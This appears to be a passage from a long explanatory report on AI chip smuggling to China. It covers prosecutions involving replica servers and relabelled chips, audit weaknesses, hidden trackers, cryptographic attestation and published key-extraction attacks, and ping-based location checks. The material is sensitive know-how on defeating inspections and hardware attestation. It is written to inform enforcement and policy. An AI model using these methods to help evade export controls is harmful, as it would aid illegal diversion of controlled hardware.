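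Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and a policy change has complicated their prosecution. On the day the Department of Justice announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The judge in Houston later ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications about the new policy and indicated he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the demand in the June 2026 order that postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the relabelling as an allegation.

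### The replicas in the warehouse

In a larger case that became public in March 2026, the defendants allegedly made worthless objects look like AI servers, whereas Hsu's customers wanted valuable goods to look ordinary.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that it is the manufacturer in the case.

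Prosecutors say the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Between 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth. Many of the servers went from American assembly plants to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 1,275 machines.

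As orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that, according to the indictment, Liaw and Chang then took steps to get the holds lifted. The indictment also alleges that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

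The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's products, in Company-1's storage sites for auditors to count. The real servers had already gone to China. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes.

The Commerce Department then arranged its own post-shipment verification, a visit to check whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. On 18 December 2025, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in a rented warehouse with some of the same replicas. They unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the machines back in Supermicro boxes. Warm air softens the glue, so a sticker can come off in one piece. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors also accuse Sun of answering the inspectors' questions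 while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

It is unclear whether the Commerce officer believed any of this. The Department of Justice calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection, and prosecutors charged the three men three months later. The August audit looks more like a failed inspection, because the compliance team recorded a count of machines that were supposedly already in China.

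Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. The plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy to divert servers, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or what anyone else did.

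Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said that the individuals deceived the company. The company also says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

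In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips, and they say 74 of the servers entered China. In October the Department of Justice announced another server case in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

### What the auditors counted

An auditor who matches 2,107 stickers to a list of 2,107 serial numbers has verified only that the stickers are in the building. The auditor assumes that each sticker is on its original machine, that the machine contains AI chips and that the chips work. These assumptions are reasonable in an ordinary stock check, where nobody gains from a false count. But in this case, the people showing the auditors around allegedly included some of those who had moved the servers.

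The stickers could also be reused. If a label comes off cleanly, the same replica can stand in for one server in August and another in December. A label that tears when peeled would have made this harder, although a smuggler could print a new one, and experts have defeated far more elaborate seals within minutes.

Several other checks would have exposed a non-working replica, at different costs in time.

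| Check | What happens with a replica | How a smuggler might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | It passes | Fill the boxes with anything |
| Read the serial-number stickers | It passes if someone has moved or copied the sticker | Prepare the stickers before the visit |
| Open the case and look for the chips | It fails if the case is empty | Put broken or imitation parts inside |
| Switch it on and run a demanding calculation | It fails | Steer the inspector towards a few genuine servers |
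| Read the number stored in each chip and compare it with the maker's records | It fails | Forge the chip's electronic identity |

Switching a server on is probably the best simple test. A convincing shell is cheap compared with a working server, but a machine that performs an AI server's calculations at full speed must contain chips of about that quality. The test is slow, though, and a warehouse may not have enough power for it, because eight H100s alone can draw a total of 5.6 kilowatts. An inspector could instead have a few servers taken to a data centre and stay with them on the way.

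An inspector would not have to test all 2,107 machines. If every machine were a replica, the first test would reveal the fraud. If a tenth were replicas, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent. Small thefts are much harder to find this way. If only 21 machines were replicas, the inspector would need to test about 280 to have the same chance of finding one.

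These odds hold only if the inspector chooses which machines to check. A buyer who "managed access", as Company-1's executives allegedly did, could put working servers near the door and say the rest were hard to reach. The inspector should therefore pick serial numbers at random from the seller's list and ask to see those machines, wherever they are in the stack.

The stickers were allegedly still being moved the day before the Commerce visit, so an inspector who arrived two days early might have found replicas with the wrong numbers, or none. This illustrates Rehman's objection to announced inspections. But an unannounced visit would not have helped if the replicas already had the right stickers and the inspector only read them.

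Some checks don't involve the servers. An auditor could have asked the landlord about the data-centre leases, which were false, according to the indictment. It was also odd for a company to spend $2.5 billion on servers and keep thousands in storage, because AI chips lose value as newer models come out and earn nothing in storage. There may be an innocent reason, such as an unfinished building, but an auditor could visit the site to check.

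A buyer who claimed to be using the servers would be expected to leave more traces. At eight chips each, 2,107 servers would contain 16,856 AI chips, slightly more than Meta used in the training run that faults kept interrupting. Running that many chips would require a lot of electricity and a steady supply of spare parts, and the manufacturer should be suspicious if the operator never asked about a fault. Stored servers leave no such traces, which may be one reason to tell auditors that the machines are in storage.

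### Trackers in the packaging

Investigators can also follow a shipment without telling the people who handle it. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might end up in China (summarized in Nusca 2025, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*). Authorities used the trackers only on shipments already under investigation, to build cases against smugglers. American law enforcement has used location trackers this way for decades, but their use on chips is fairly new.

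The shipments involved Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Investigators typically put the trackers in the packaging. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller, and investigators sometimes used both together. Reuters described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. A smuggler who found a large tracker might stop looking for others, although Reuters did not say whether investigators intended this.

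Nusca names the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI as the agencies likely to be involved. It was unclear who installed the devices or at what point on the journey. The manufacturers may not have known about them. Dell told Reuters it was not aware of such a government initiative, Supermicro would not discuss its security practices, and Nvidia declined to comment. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

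Resellers had already noticed the trackers. One person in the trade told Reuters they had seen pictures and videos of other resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Another said that people who divert chips to China routinely search shipments for trackers.

A smuggler may get rid of a tracker without looking for it. In the Supermicro-linked case, the logistics firm allegedly moved the servers into unmarked boxes before they left for China. A tracker in the original cardboard would have stayed behind, and its last reports would have come from a warehouse in Southeast Asia, where the servers were supposed to be. A tracker inside the server would travel further, but the steel case weakens its signal, and its battery eventually runs out unless it can draw power from the server. The Department of Justice's announcements of the two prosecutions mention no trackers.

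Alarm tags work mainly by deterring thieves who see them. Hidden trackers have almost the opposite purpose, since they can't deter a thief who doesn't know about them. Police similarly hide trackers in bait cars and bait bicycles, then follow whoever takes them. One arrest may solve several thefts if the thief leads police to a garage full of stolen bicycles.

A tracked shipment could likewise lead investigators to a freight firm, a relabelling warehouse and a buyer that aren't named on any export form. Each stop is evidence of a route, and repeated shipments along the same route are hard to explain as a mistake. But tracking doesn't show who knew where the shipment was going. Prosecutors have to prove intent, so they would still need messages, payments or a witness.

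In the Gatekeeper case, agents used a ransom as a different kind of bait. They already had the chips and wanted to find out who would pay to get them back. The buyers' side sent a team to the warehouse, paid $1 million into a government account and sent three lorries. This evidence seems more useful in court than a record of where a box had been.

Because investigators choose which shipments to track, they also avoid the false alarms that would make an alarm tag impractical at a border. If a shipment is supposed to stay in Malaysia, its tracker gives them no reason to act until it leaves, and if it appears in Shenzhen, the cause is unlikely to be an innocent mistake like those cashiers make with retail tags. But this method covers fewer shipments, since investigators have to suspect a shipment before they can follow it. Hsu's first order went from a well-known seller to a Texan company, with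 an American user on the form, and would have been unlikely to get a tracker.

Putting trackers in every shipment would solve that problem, but every smuggler would then know to search for them, and lawful buyers would find American tracking devices in equipment they had paid for. The publicity may have deterred some smugglers, because any box might now contain a tracker, though no one knows how many. A well-organized network would only have to search each shipment thoroughly and repackage it.

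### Price tags and dishonest staff

Shops face a simple version of the SANDKYAN trick when a customer moves the barcode from a cheap item to an expensive one and pays the lower price. The barcode is genuine and the scanner reads it correctly, but it belongs to a different item. Relabelled chips passed as adapters in much the same way. Moving a real server's sticker to a replica instead makes the less valuable item pass for the more valuable one, which is more like leaving an empty box on the shelf to keep the stock count right.

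A shop's main defence is to compare the label with the goods. If the screen shows "onions" and the cashier sees a bottle of whisky, the cashier stops the sale. Many self-service tills weigh the item for the same reason. The method works because a cashier can recognize whisky at a glance, but an auditor can't tell a working AI server from a good replica by the front of the case, and may never have seen the inside of one. Weighing a few might still have helped, since an empty shell is lighter than a machine full of chips and metal cooling parts, but anyone able to build a replica could add scrap iron to make it heavier.

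In both smuggling cases, the label was on the outside, and the people trusted to look after the goods allegedly changed it. This is closer to theft by staff than to shoplifting, because shoplifters have to work around the staff. An employee who steals, as some did at Clothesco, can switch off the alarm, alter the stock record or do the count themselves.

The Supermicro indictment alleges dishonesty on both sides of the sale. Company-1 allegedly lied about its purchases, and two managers at the manufacturer allegedly helped it deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Prosecutors say the aim was to drive sales. Giving the manufacturer better tracking tools may therefore not be enough, because some of its employees may be better off not knowing where the servers are.

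Retailers deal with dishonest employees largely by separating tasks. The person who orders the stock doesn't count it, and someone from another store or an outside firm does the annual check. The equivalent for AI servers would be an auditor chosen by neither the sales department nor the customer, who could hold a shipment until the check is finished. Supermicro had a separate compliance team that placed holds, but according to the indictment, a board member and a general manager could get those holds removed.

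A tip exposed the relabelling in New Jersey. Grunewald told The Wire China that someone had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart", and he supports a bill that would pay people for information about export violations, possibly with a share of the penalty. Such a reward might work well against schemes like these because they involve many people, any of whom could tell BIS more than it could learn from the stickers. Gong's alleged chat group had at least 20 members, and someone had to build, deliver and unpack thousands of replica servers.

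## Whether a chip's identity can be copied

A replica server has no working AI chips, so it would fail any check that requires a response from them. But the check is of little use if another machine can send a response that passes as the chip's. When people object that software can clone a chip but not a package, "cloning" can mean four different things, ranging from easy to impossible.

| What someone copies or borrows | How hard it is | What it achieves |
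|---|---|---|
| The serial number that software reports | Easy for anyone who controls the server | Passes a check that only reads the number |
| The secret key inside the chip | Hard; researchers have done it on server processors, but apparently not on AI chips | Lets another machine answer in the chip's name |
| The real chip's answers, by passing questions on to it | Easy, unless the checker notices the delay | Makes the chip seem to be somewhere else |
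| The chip's computing power | Impossible in software | Nothing, since the copy would be far too slow |

### Numbers that anyone can repeat

An AI chip has a serial number that the server's owner can read with a management program. A dishonest owner can alter the program to display any number. An inspector who reads the number off the owner's screen therefore learns little more than they would from a sticker, although faking the number takes some programming rather than heating a sticker to peel it off.

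Mobile phones have a similar number, the IMEI. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a phone sends this number when it joins a network, and the network can refuse the phone if someone has reported it stolen. The phone sends the same number every time, like an ordinary RFID tag. On some phones, thieves can evade the block by changing the number.

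### How a chip proves its identity

A stronger check requires something that only the chip can calculate. The chip uses a private key, a number that stays in the chip, to calculate a signature on a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, a linked number that doesn't need to be secret. Working out the private key from the public one should be impractical.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's data-centre chips, describes most of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

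1. During manufacture, Nvidia sets a secret key in the chip's fuses, which keep their setting permanently.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. The person checking the chip sends it a fresh random number.
4. The chip combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key. It uses that key to sign a report containing the random number and 64 records of its firmware and settings.
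5. The checker's software verifies the signature and follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia's own. It asks an Nvidia service whether the company has withdrawn any of them, and compares the records with Nvidia's reference values.

The signed report is called an attestation. The random number makes a recorded reply useless, as it does with the more secure RFID tags.

A factory key can also be cheaper than guarding chips in transit. Infineon, a German chipmaker, considered having a subcontractor do the final programming and testing in isolated, secure rooms. An Infineon director told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Instead, the company installs a key at the factory that the customer can use to confirm where the chip came from.

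Nvidia and other makers designed attestation for cloud customers, not export agencies. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the equivalent system on AMD's server processors, explains that without it, a cloud company could alter a customer's program and claim to be running the original. The customer mainly needs the result before sending any data, and Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at startup. An exporter would want to repeat it for years. That seems feasible, since *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that checks its machines about 20 times a day.

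Genuine chips can also fail attestation. Nvidia repairs some H100-generation chips by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements that the checker compares with the reference values. Nvidia warns that some repaired chips may fail with certain versions of its software. An export agency that treated every failure as evidence of smuggling could wrongly accuse customers whose chips Nvidia had repaired.

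### Keys taken from server processors

All this depends on the owner being unable to read the chip's private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that an owner who could read it might load it onto another chip and use that chip to answer from a different place.

In October 2025 researchers showed that they could take such a key from a modern server with a device built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They attacked the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the server's owner should not be able to read. The device observes the encrypted data passing between the processor and its memory. Because the processor encrypts the same data in the same way each time, the researchers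 could use the repetitions to recover a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false attestations on any computer.

They took a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. This worked because the Intel processor's attestation was supposed to show that the rest of the machine could be trusted, and they could now forge it. They then ran AI programs without any of the protection that the attestations certified.

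Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product is still not meant to defend against physical attacks of this type. For the same reason, AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

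The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the makers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly what this technology should protect against. The defence is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building and has a reputation to lose. It is much less useful to an exporter, whose adversary may own the building. The attack needs physical access and control of the operating system, and a buyer who diverts chips has both from the day of delivery.

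A second attack uses only software and needs no physical access. AMD derives a different signing key for each version of its firmware by repeatedly scrambling one root secret. Each version can calculate the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, so a thief who exploits a flaw in old firmware should get only outdated keys. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret itself from AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. They could then forge an attestation for any firmware version, including ones AMD had released to fix security flaws.

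Shen and Qin needed full control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which its owner would normally have. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. But the processors already sold still contain the flaw, and updating the firmware does not help once somebody knows the root secret.

### Could someone do the same to an AI chip?

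None of this work extracted a key from an AI chip, and the attack on server memory would not apply directly to one. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is on the same piece of silicon as the processor, where it is very small and hard to remove. A thief would need highly specialized tools.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) mention tools that could help extract a chip's secret keys, including focused ion beams, which can cut into a chip at microscopic scale, and laser microscopes that can reveal stored values. They cite successful attacks on other kinds of chip and judge that Nvidia's keys could "potentially" be extracted with the same methods. They also cite Nvidia's documentation as showing that the company did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone holding the chip. Happel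 works for TamperSec, a hardware security company, so he has some interest in the problem being serious.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the private key in an advanced chip "unextractable". GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, and researchers' attacks on other processors give good reason to doubt it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious, finding it unclear whether current chips could resist physical extraction. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence, since the absence of a public attack could mean that the keys are well protected or that few people have been willing to ruin expensive chips trying.

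There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of what it would cost to extract the key from each AI chip. University laboratories rent out ion beams for roughly $100 to $350 an hour, but machine time may be a small part of the total cost. The first extraction would require finding the key among billions of transistors, and would probably destroy some chips in the process.

Suppose a smuggler could sell chips for $50,000 each, and a method of copying a chip's key cost $2 million to develop and $5,000 per chip to apply. Copying the keys of 20 chips would cost $105,000 a chip, more than the chips are worth. For 1,000 chips, the cost would fall to $7,000 each, which the smuggler might accept. These figures are invented, but under most assumptions the cost per chip would be much lower for large quantities. Keys would therefore deter small resellers much more than a large network or a government.

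The smuggler would also need to extract the key without destroying the chip, because a copied identity in Malaysia is useless without a working chip to sell in China.

Retired chips present another risk. Maarten Bron of the testing company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone might extract the identifiers from a retired processor and use them to give another one "an entirely different life". A smuggled chip could then pass as one that its owner had lawfully thrown away. It would not matter if the extraction destroyed the retired chip.

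### Passing the question to the real chip

A smuggler may be able to pass an identity check by relaying it, without extracting anything from the chip. If the chips are in China, a small computer in Malaysia can receive each question, forward it to the right chip and send back the answer. The signature will be correct because the genuine chip made it. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, Nvidia's identity check is strong but doesn't establish where the machine is. Relaying takes extra time, which a checker might notice by timing the reply.

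Relaying is hard to rule out because most AI chips can't communicate over the internet by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to carry their messages. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, says that this processor should pass on only messages the AI chip has signed, and must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. The two processors are harder to separate in newer products that place them close together.

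Cloud security researchers have been working on the same problem. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats relaying a check to an honest machine elsewhere as its main threat. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes how to detect an attestation borrowed from another machine. Two programs each derive a secret from the hardware they run on. One encrypts the checker's random number with its secret, and the other can decrypt it only if it derived the same secret, which requires both programs to be on the same machine.

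This would help against someone who combines one computer's processor with another's attestation. It would do little about a complete server moved to China, because its parts are still together and a relay in Malaysia could forward the whole exchange.

Since the 2025 attack, some networks that relied on attestation have begun checking that their processors are in secure cloud data centres, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. This remedy is harder for an exporter to use because it relies on a trusted location to make up for weak keys, and an exporter has to rely on a diverted chip's key to check its location. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identified a related gap in the draft Chip Security Act, which did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised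 the protected part of the processor.

### Using the chip's own irregularities

Instead of storing a key, a chip can derive one from small manufacturing variations, using a physically unclonable function (PUF). A common version uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two nearly identical halves, and when the power comes on, slight differences between them push it towards 0 or 1. Thousands of cells give a pattern that is different for every chip. Only a few cells vary from one start to the next, so the chip stores correction data that lets it recover the same key each time.

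When the power is off, the chip contains no key for a microscope to find, but the key has to exist while the chip uses it. The term "unclonable" is also an exaggeration. In 2013 researchers in Berlin read the start-up pattern of a simple microcontroller and physically altered a second one to give the same pattern. An AI chip would be harder to alter this way because its features are much smaller.

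Tee and Happel used irregularities in the chip's behaviour to identify it. Earlier work such as *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had distinguished seemingly identical graphics chips by small differences in the speed of their parts. Tee and Happel's program makes an AI chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they do so, which differs between chips. The checker can change the race by sending a different starting number, so replaying an old result won't pass a new check.

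Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified all of them. If a 1.2 per cent error rate held for 10,000 chips, each round of single runs would misidentify about 120. The rate could easily be higher, because a larger group would contain more chips that resemble each other. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip fast enough. The method is attractive mainly because it could run as software on chips already in use, provided the maker had recorded their fingerprints before selling them.

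The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried putting a separate identity tag inside the chip's package. Its SHIELD programme, announced in 2014, was meant to catch counterfeit and recycled parts in military equipment. DARPA wanted the tag, called a "dielet", to be 0.1 millimetres across and cost less than a cent, with no battery and no electrical connection to the chip it protected. An inspector would hold a probe near the package to power the dielet, and a server would send it a challenge. The dielet would return an encrypted answer, along with readings from sensors that recorded signs of tampering. DARPA also wanted the dielet to break if anyone tried to move it to another package.

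SHIELD doesn't seem to have led chipmakers to adopt such tags widely. A dielet would have made it hard to pass off another part as an Nvidia chip, as long as an inspector had the probe and access to the package. But an inspector would have had to visit a chip in Malaysia to read its dielet, and a chip with its own key doesn't need a second device to identify it.

A package could instead destroy the chip when someone tries to open it. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, proposed adding this protection where the chip is packaged. It would work against a smuggler who needs both the key and a working chip, but a false alarm could cost an honest owner $50,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that location checks built into hardware with strong tamper resistance still need research.

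### What a copied key can't do

Obtaining a chip's key does not reproduce its computing power. Software can imitate an H100 and eventually get the same results, but other processors must do the arithmetic. At its peak, an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A laptop that managed a trillion a second would need more than half an hour to match one second of that work, even without the extra computation needed to imitate another chip. A company that could manufacture equally powerful chips in quantity would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia's.

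A smuggler therefore can't use one stolen key to create extra computing power in China, but can use it to hide a chip's absence. Suppose a buyer extracts the keys from 100 AI chips in Malaysia and then moves the chips to China. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer every identity check, while the chips in China answered none. A register that looked for the same identity in two places wouldn't detect the move. The buyer would need all 100 keys because each chip has its own, whereas a good replica sticker takes only a few minutes to print.

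A checker could make this harder by asking for a demanding calculation along with the signature. One genuine chip left in Malaysia might handle 100 such requests in turn, but not all at once. The buyer could still pass by renting 100 chips for an hour, for about $300 at $3 each, because a correct result doesn't show which chip produced it. Frequent surprise tests would raise the cost, but they would also interrupt honest operators' work.

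More simply, an inspector standing next to the server can cut off its network connections before asking for both the signature and the calculation. A replica with a copied key could still sign, but it would have no AI chip to do the calculation and could not reach one elsewhere.

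## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Ping-based location verification narrows down where a chip can be by timing its answers. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, called a ping, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so relaying a ping from Malaysia to a chip in China and back takes time. A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but very little can be concluded from a slow one.

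### From a delay to a distance

A check works roughly as follows:

1. The company or agency in charge sets up "landmark" servers at known places, mostly by renting machines from cloud companies. It puts more of them in countries that buy many AI chips and near the borders of countries where the chips are forbidden.
2. It measures the usual delays between landmarks to learn how each network behaves.
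3. The data centre sets up its network so that the AI chip can exchange messages with the landmarks.
4. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
5. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
6. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
7. The landmark repeats the exchange many times and keeps the shortest time, because heavy traffic can slow a message down but can't speed it up.
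8. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere that is consistent with all the results. The whole check happens again days or weeks later.

If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than d = v × t / 2. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of up to 100 km. A signal in a vacuum, or a radio signal in air, travels about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 150 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

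Take a landmark in Singapore. The nearest substantial Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away.

| Fastest answer | Limit if the whole route is fibre | Limit at the speed of light | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only if part of the route is faster than fibre |
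| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A careful checker would assume the signal travels at the speed of light rather than the slower speed of signals in optical fibre, because a smuggler might send it part of the way by radio or satellite. An answer within 5 ms rules out China at either speed. An answer after 40 ms could come from Beijing or from a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection. A landmark closer to the chip would help much more than a better clock.

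The chip also needs time to sign its answer. If signing took 10 ms, a chip in the same building as the landmark might appear to be up to 1,500 km away. The checker can safely subtract the shortest time that model of chip could take to sign, but subtracting more would make a distant chip look closer than it is.

Checking location by signal delay is difficult near borders because the reply must arrive so quickly. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light. Southern Malaysia, next to Singapore and far from China, is a much easier case.

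### Why a smuggler can't speed up the answer

A chip's owner can easily delay an answer, for example by holding it on another computer for 30 ms, but that only enlarges the area in which the chip might be. To make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Malaysia, the owner would need the answer to arrive sooner, and the distance prevents that. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 17 ms at the speed of light and 26 ms in fibre. A relay in Malaysia doesn't shorten the trip, because the chip still has to receive each random number before signing it. The owner doesn't know the numbers in advance, so can't prepare answers to them. The remaining way to cheat is to extract the chip's key and let a computer in Malaysia answer for it.

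Slow answers can be a warning because they widen the area where the chip could be. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an unusually large possible area, or one that includes a hostile country, would look suspicious and oblige the company to alert the authorities. One slow answer probably means a busy network, but if a chip answered in 4 ms every week until June and has never taken less than 30 ms since, its owner should have to explain the change.

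Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is far more precise than delay checks, but IAPS judged it easier to fake. A GPS receiver works out its position from signals that satellites broadcast in a published format. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a small transmitter near the antenna can drown them out with false ones. The owner could also alter the position that the server reports. GPS also works badly inside data centres, as Transformer explains. The lower precision of delay checks often doesn't matter, because export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

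The checker only needs to rule out forbidden places, not find the chip. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China. An honest owner has a reason to cooperate, because passing the test removes suspicion.

### How pings compare with other checks

In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five ways to check where exported chips are: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

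CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The ways of cheating in this table are illustrations, not CSET's findings.

| Method | How a dishonest buyer might cheat | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Prepare replicas before an announced visit | Yes |
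| Mail-in inspection | Bring a few chips back from China and post them | No |
| Video inspection | Film the chips in another country | No |
| Inventory tool | Alter the software or its reports | No |
| GPS | Imitate the satellites' signals | No |
| Topology-based geolocation | Send the chip's traffic through another country | No |
| Pings | Extract the chip's key | Yes |

After the replicas in the Supermicro-linked case, a pass for physical inspection makes sense only if the inspector chooses the machines and tests them.

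In a companion article on cost, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated the cost of inspections and pings in each, along with the number of diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET still recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

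The result is plausible because a ping costs almost nothing once the system exists. IAPS estimated that setting up a delay-based system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, which is under $10 per chip for 100,000 chips. If an inspector's visit to a site with 800 chips cost $8,000, it would also come to $10 per chip, but it would provide information about only one day.

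The ten million scenarios show that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular guess about prices or smuggling rates, but they aren't evidence of how well pings would work against real smugglers who have studied the system. If someone found a cheap way to extract keys, pings might detect very little at any price.

Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have "serious limitations that reduce" their usefulness, and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. He does not expect any enforcement method to stop smuggling completely. He describes the aim as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings, and a system that misses many individual chips could still be useful for that.

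### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product that reports where chips are. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for companies that run AI chips in several data centres. The tool is free and open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It shows owners all their chips together, monitors the condition of the machines and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

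The system was optional for customers at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region now had to register with it to become official Nvidia cloud partners.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia describes the tool as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites itself. The announcement came the week Huang was due to testify to Congress about China's access to the company's chips.

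A hundred thousand chips is a useful start but a small share of the problem. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Many of the owners using the tool probably signed up while it was optional, which a smuggler is unlikely to do. The new requirement should reach some less willing customers, but a front company can avoid it by buying through a reseller and never presenting itself as a cloud provider. Hsu's first order in the Gatekeeper case named an American user, so a rule for foreign cloud companies would not have applied to it.

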